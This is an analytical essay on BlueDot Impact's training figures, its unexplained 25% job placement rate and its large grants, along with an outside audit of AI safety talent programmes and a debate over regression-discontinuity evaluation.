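BlueDot appears to have published no annual report for 2024 or 2025. The nearest substitute is *What we're building at BlueDot*, a strategy post dated 12 September 2026 by Erwan, now its chief executive. The other posts BlueDot listed on its blog between April and November 2026 cover its working principles, its expense policy, how to facilitate a discussion and a four-day experiment called Context Week. None of their titles suggests a review of results. The figures for these years therefore come from BlueDot's homepage, its history page and passing remarks in other posts.

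BlueDot Impact's strategy is to find capable people to take charge of unsolved problems in AI safety and biosecurity. It likewise advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve instead of from open jobs. Yet the main result on its homepage is a job placement rate. That rate might not count someone who starts a valuable project without joining an organisation, even though that person would be a success under the strategy. It would probably count someone who takes a job that three other applicants could have done equally well.

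### How many people BlueDot has trained

BlueDot's totals are hard to fit together. The table sets them beside an outside estimate for 2024 by Gergo, an organiser of local groups.

| Where the figure appears | Period | People |
|---|---|---|
| History page | 2022 | 400 |
| History page | 2023 | 900 |
| *Case for Support* | 2023 | 800 |
| 2023 impact report | 2022 to March 2024 | over 2,000 |
| History page | 2024 | 3,500 |
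| Gergo's estimate | 2024 | about 2,500 |
| Post on new courses, 2025 | All years | about 5,000 |
| History page | All years to 2026 | over 10,000 |

The first gap is the largest in proportion. The history page gives 1,300 people for 2022 and 2023 together (400 and 900), at least 700 fewer than the impact report's total for almost the same period. The real gap is wider, because the impact report counted only the AI safety courses, while the 900 probably includes about 100 people on the pandemics pilot. The 400 may leave out later rounds in 2022, since the history page describes it as the intake of BlueDot's first AI safety course. BlueDot may also have counted enrolments in one place and individuals in the other, so that a person who took two courses counted twice among the enrolments.

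The history page's figure of 3,500 for 2024 could be the number for that year or a running total. If it is for the year, the page's figures add up to 4,800 by the end of 2024, close to the roughly 5,000 that BlueDot gave in 2025 when it announced a new set of courses. If it is a running total, BlueDot trained about 2,200 people in 2024, which is closer to Gergo's 2,500. The first reading seems more likely, because the 2023 entry is clearly for one year. In that case, Gergo may have left out a course or counted only people who finished.

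The last jump, from 5,000 to over 10,000, is plausible because BlueDot began running courses monthly in 2025, and by that spring it was starting a five-day introductory course almost every week. But the training had become shorter. The original eight weeks of reading and discussion took about 38 hours, based on the 2021 average of 4.8 hours a week, and were followed by an optional project. Most people now start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course that BlueDot recommends as preparation for its others. Taking courses in sequence also makes double counting more likely, unless the staff count returning participants only once.

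### The 25% placement rate

On its homepage in November 2026, BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It did not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain how it arrived at the figure.

In an October 2026 podcast, Erwan estimated that "something like two to three thousand people" work full-time on making AI go well. If the one-quarter rate applied to all 10,000 people BlueDot had trained, and "impactful roles" meant full-time jobs in that field, BlueDot's graduates would hold 2,500 of those jobs. That is five-sixths of the field at his higher estimate and more than the whole field at his lower one. Many people in the field never took a BlueDot course, so at least one of the two assumptions must be wrong.

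The number of graduates is probably much smaller than 10,000. As worded, the rate covers only people who completed a course, and in June 2024 only 67% of participants attended the last learning session. It also excludes people who graduated less than six months ago. BlueDot may know the outcomes only of people who answered a survey. The table applies these restrictions in turn, with assumed numbers for the last two.

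| Group | People | A quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trained | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Completed a course, if 67% did | 6,700 | 1,675 |
| Of these, finished at least six months ago, if half did | 3,350 | about 840 |
| Of these, answered a survey, if half did | 1,675 | about 420 |

Even 840 would be more than a quarter of the field by Erwan's estimate. 420 is more plausible, but a rate based on survey answers may not hold for the people who didn't reply. If none of them had found such a role, the true rate would be 12.5%.

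A broad definition would also explain the number. BlueDot teaches biosecurity, so jobs in pandemic preparedness presumably count, and Erwan's estimate excludes these. The definition might also include fellowships, government jobs that touch on AI, or any job at an AI company. In a post about helping people start new organisations, BlueDot wrote that it places its "highest-potential people" in impactful jobs "at AI companies, governments and non-profits", which is broad enough to cover all of these. BlueDot also awards grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field. If a graduate living on such a grant counts as having landed a role, BlueDot can raise its placement rate by awarding more of these grants.

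The follow-up of the 2022 course was much more informative, but its net increase of 31 percentage points can't be compared with the 25%, because the period, the group and probably the definition of success differ. It is also unclear whether the 25% includes people who moved from one relevant job to another.

BlueDot has a strong reason to care about scale. In the post about new organisations, it argued that the full-time AI safety workforce needs to grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030. If 25% of its graduates went into this work, BlueDot would need about 392,000 graduates to supply all the additional workers.

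### The grants

Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot £300,000 in 2023, recommended about $5 million in 2024 and gave $25.6 million in 2025. The 2025 grant was roughly seventy times the 2023 one. By BlueDot's own count, it had raised a total of about $35 million after the 2025 grant and $71 million by late 2026. The history page does not list the newer donors.

These sums are far more than the courses alone would need. In 2024, BlueDot expected to spend $500 to $1,000 per participant in a large round. At that price, $25.6 million would pay to train 25,600 to 51,200 people. But BlueDot has expanded beyond its courses. It grew from six staff in March 2025 to 20 by late 2026, and planned to have 50 within a year. It also moved its headquarters to San Francisco, started in-person programmes and awarded $12.6 million in grants of its own. Dividing the money raised by the number of graduates would therefore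 greatly overstate the cost of training each one, particularly as BlueDot has probably not spent all the money.

It also means that the 2024 estimates of cost per student no longer describe the organisation well. A donor in 2026 would want to know what an in-person programme or career grant achieves, and how many participants and grantees would have changed careers anyway. BlueDot chooses these people because they have already decided to work on AI safety, so the selection effect is likely stronger than in the online courses.

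Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have published an estimate of how many careers BlueDot changed. It may have made one privately. That possibility came up when outsiders began to question the evidence.

### The case for local courses

Gergo's essay of March 2025 was friendly to BlueDot but criticised funders and experienced organisers for habitually asking anyone who wanted to start a local course, "Why not just send people to BlueDot?" Gergo argued that BlueDot could not take everyone, that local organisers gain experience that leads to larger projects, and that personal contacts matter in places such as Brussels. Gergo had helped found a marketing organisation for local groups, and so had a stake in the question, but still advised most people to use BlueDot unless a good local alternative existed.

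The essay also gave acceptance rates for BlueDot's recent courses:

| Course | Length | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 12 weeks | 47% |
| AI alignment | 12 weeks | 28% |
| Economics of transformative AI | 9 weeks | 27% |
| Introduction to transformative AI | 5 days | about 60–70% |

Gergo knew several promising people whom BlueDot had rejected. A BlueDot staff member agreed that this happened, often because someone was bad at written applications, and added that BlueDot sometimes accepted people on their third or fourth attempt. An online course run from Hungary attracted people who had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected.

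Vasco, the commenter who proposed comparing courses by the quality-adjusted years of research they add per dollar, asked whether local groups did better than BlueDot. Gergo had noted in the essay that AIS Collab, a volunteer project, had served about 400 participants for little more than the price of a Zoom account. That figure excludes the value of the volunteers' time. Gergo also suggested that funders might still prefer BlueDot because assessing ten small groups takes a grantmaker much longer than assessing one large organisation. Vasco agreed that this time should be included in the calculation. If a $20,000 grant takes $5,000 of staff time to assess, the local group has to achieve 25% more per dollar granted to be an equally good use of the funder's resources.

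Another commenter, who had organised local groups and facilitated for BlueDot, thought donors should consider what additional money would do. That depends partly on how promising the rejected applicants are, which only BlueDot could judge.

Erwan replied that he agreed with much of the essay and that people should not avoid a problem just because someone else is working on it. He described BlueDot as "a tiny 6-person team" and hoped it would have a competitor, as Adidas and Puma have in each other. He did not discuss cost in his reply.

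### An audit of 17 programmes

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and unconnected to the programmes she reviewed, was much more critical in 2026. She used AI to search for what 17 talent programmes had published about their results, then checked each figure against the original page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
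| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the main figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

Thomas-Walters singled out BlueDot's 25% as a figure with no definition, denominator or method, from an organisation that had raised $35 million. She contrasted it with AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and had published an outside assessment in full, including its least favourable estimate. From these and other cases, she concluded that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, believed that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He also noted that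 MATS had the most money of the 17 programmes and published a good deal of data.

The audit's criticism of the 25% figure is correct, but BlueDot's record is better than one would think from that figure alone. BlueDot had published a careful count of the 2022 participants, and in 2024 it had randomised staff feedback on projects. Neither provides a comparison group for careers, so the zero in the first row is still correct.

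Thomas-Walters also raised a problem that comparing applicants can't solve. If a course helps someone win a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good person, the graduate's career changes but the field doesn't grow. To detect this, evaluators would have to ask employers about the other candidates. The problem is probably worst for junior research jobs, because one estimate cited in the audit puts the number of people graduating from research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. It may matter less for BlueDot, which according to Gergo was most interested in experienced professionals from outside the field. AI safety organisations lack experienced managers and senior mentors, among others.

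### Comparing people on either side of the line

The audit's main proposal was to compare people just above the admission line with those just below it, as BlueDot could have done with its ranked applicants in 2024. This method, called regression discontinuity, uses a threshold score as a substitute for random assignment.

The evaluator plots the outcome against the application score, fits a separate trend on each side, and measures the gap where the two trends meet the threshold. With *Y* as the outcome, *S* as the score and *c* as the threshold, the estimated effect is:

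effect at *c* = (average *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from above) − (average *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from below)

Thomas-Walters suggested publications as a second outcome, alongside full-time work in the field after eighteen months. Programmes already hold the scores but would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them in research. To support the idea that small differences in score mean little, she cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. On a ten-point scale, the average change between the first rating and a later one was close to zero, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average".

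BlueDot would need a modified version of this design. Thomas-Walters wrote that every programme rejected a large majority of its applicants, but BlueDot had accepted about half of the applicants to its governance course in early 2025 and most applicants to its introductory course. Some of the people it rejected got in later or took a similar course elsewhere. The standard remedy is to divide the jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff by the jump in participation. For example, if 30% of people just above the cutoff and 24% of people just below it end up in the field, the difference in outcomes is 6 percentage points. If 85% of those above and 25% of those below eventually took the course, participation differs by 60 points. The estimated effect of taking the course is then 6 divided by 0.6, or 10 points.

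### Objections to the proposal

Kidd argued that MATS existed to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. He expected human-level AI within a few years and did not want to weaken a cohort for an experiment that might take 6 to 18 months to produce results. This is a reasonable objection to random admission, which another commenter had proposed, but Thomas-Walters's design uses past decisions and would not change any cohort. It can also measure speed, by comparing how long people on either side of the admissions cutoff took to find their first job. That would be especially useful for BlueDot, which credited the 2022 course with accelerating 85 careers but never estimated by how much.

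A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training camps, thought a regression discontinuity would miss the people who matter most. In a cohort of 15, it would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, but the best three might achieve more than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but bringing an exceptional researcher into the field six months sooner could still be worth more than several ordinary career changes. Neither of them had data on this. The design would help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but it would not measure how much the course does for its strongest participants.

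Having too few applicants is a more serious obstacle for most programmes. Even a simple randomised trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share working in the field, and a regression discontinuity needs considerably more. MATS had cohorts of about 60, and some of the others took fewer than 20. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that an underpowered study would find nothing and that readers would conclude the programmes didn't work. Another replied that a failure to detect an effect is not evidence that the effect is zero, which is true, but readers may still draw that conclusion. Thomas-Walters wanted to pool data from many programmes. BlueDot, with thousands of applicants a year, is one of the few that might manage a useful study alone.

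Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He doubted that independent evaluators would necessarily do better, because judging AI safety work takes specialist knowledge. Others replied that choosing between grants is a different task from measuring what a programme caused, and that outsiders cannot check a private analysis. One wanted Coefficient Giving to at least publish its estimates for grants above $10 million, which would include BlueDot's 2025 grant. Kidd's remark is not evidence that such an analysis of BlueDot exists, or of what it found.

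One reader with a background in global health found the BlueDot example "almost hard to believe" and suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to report what they were doing. Paying 600 people would cost $30,000, about 0.1% of the 2025 grant. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously shown only to funders, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. BlueDot does not appear to have replied.
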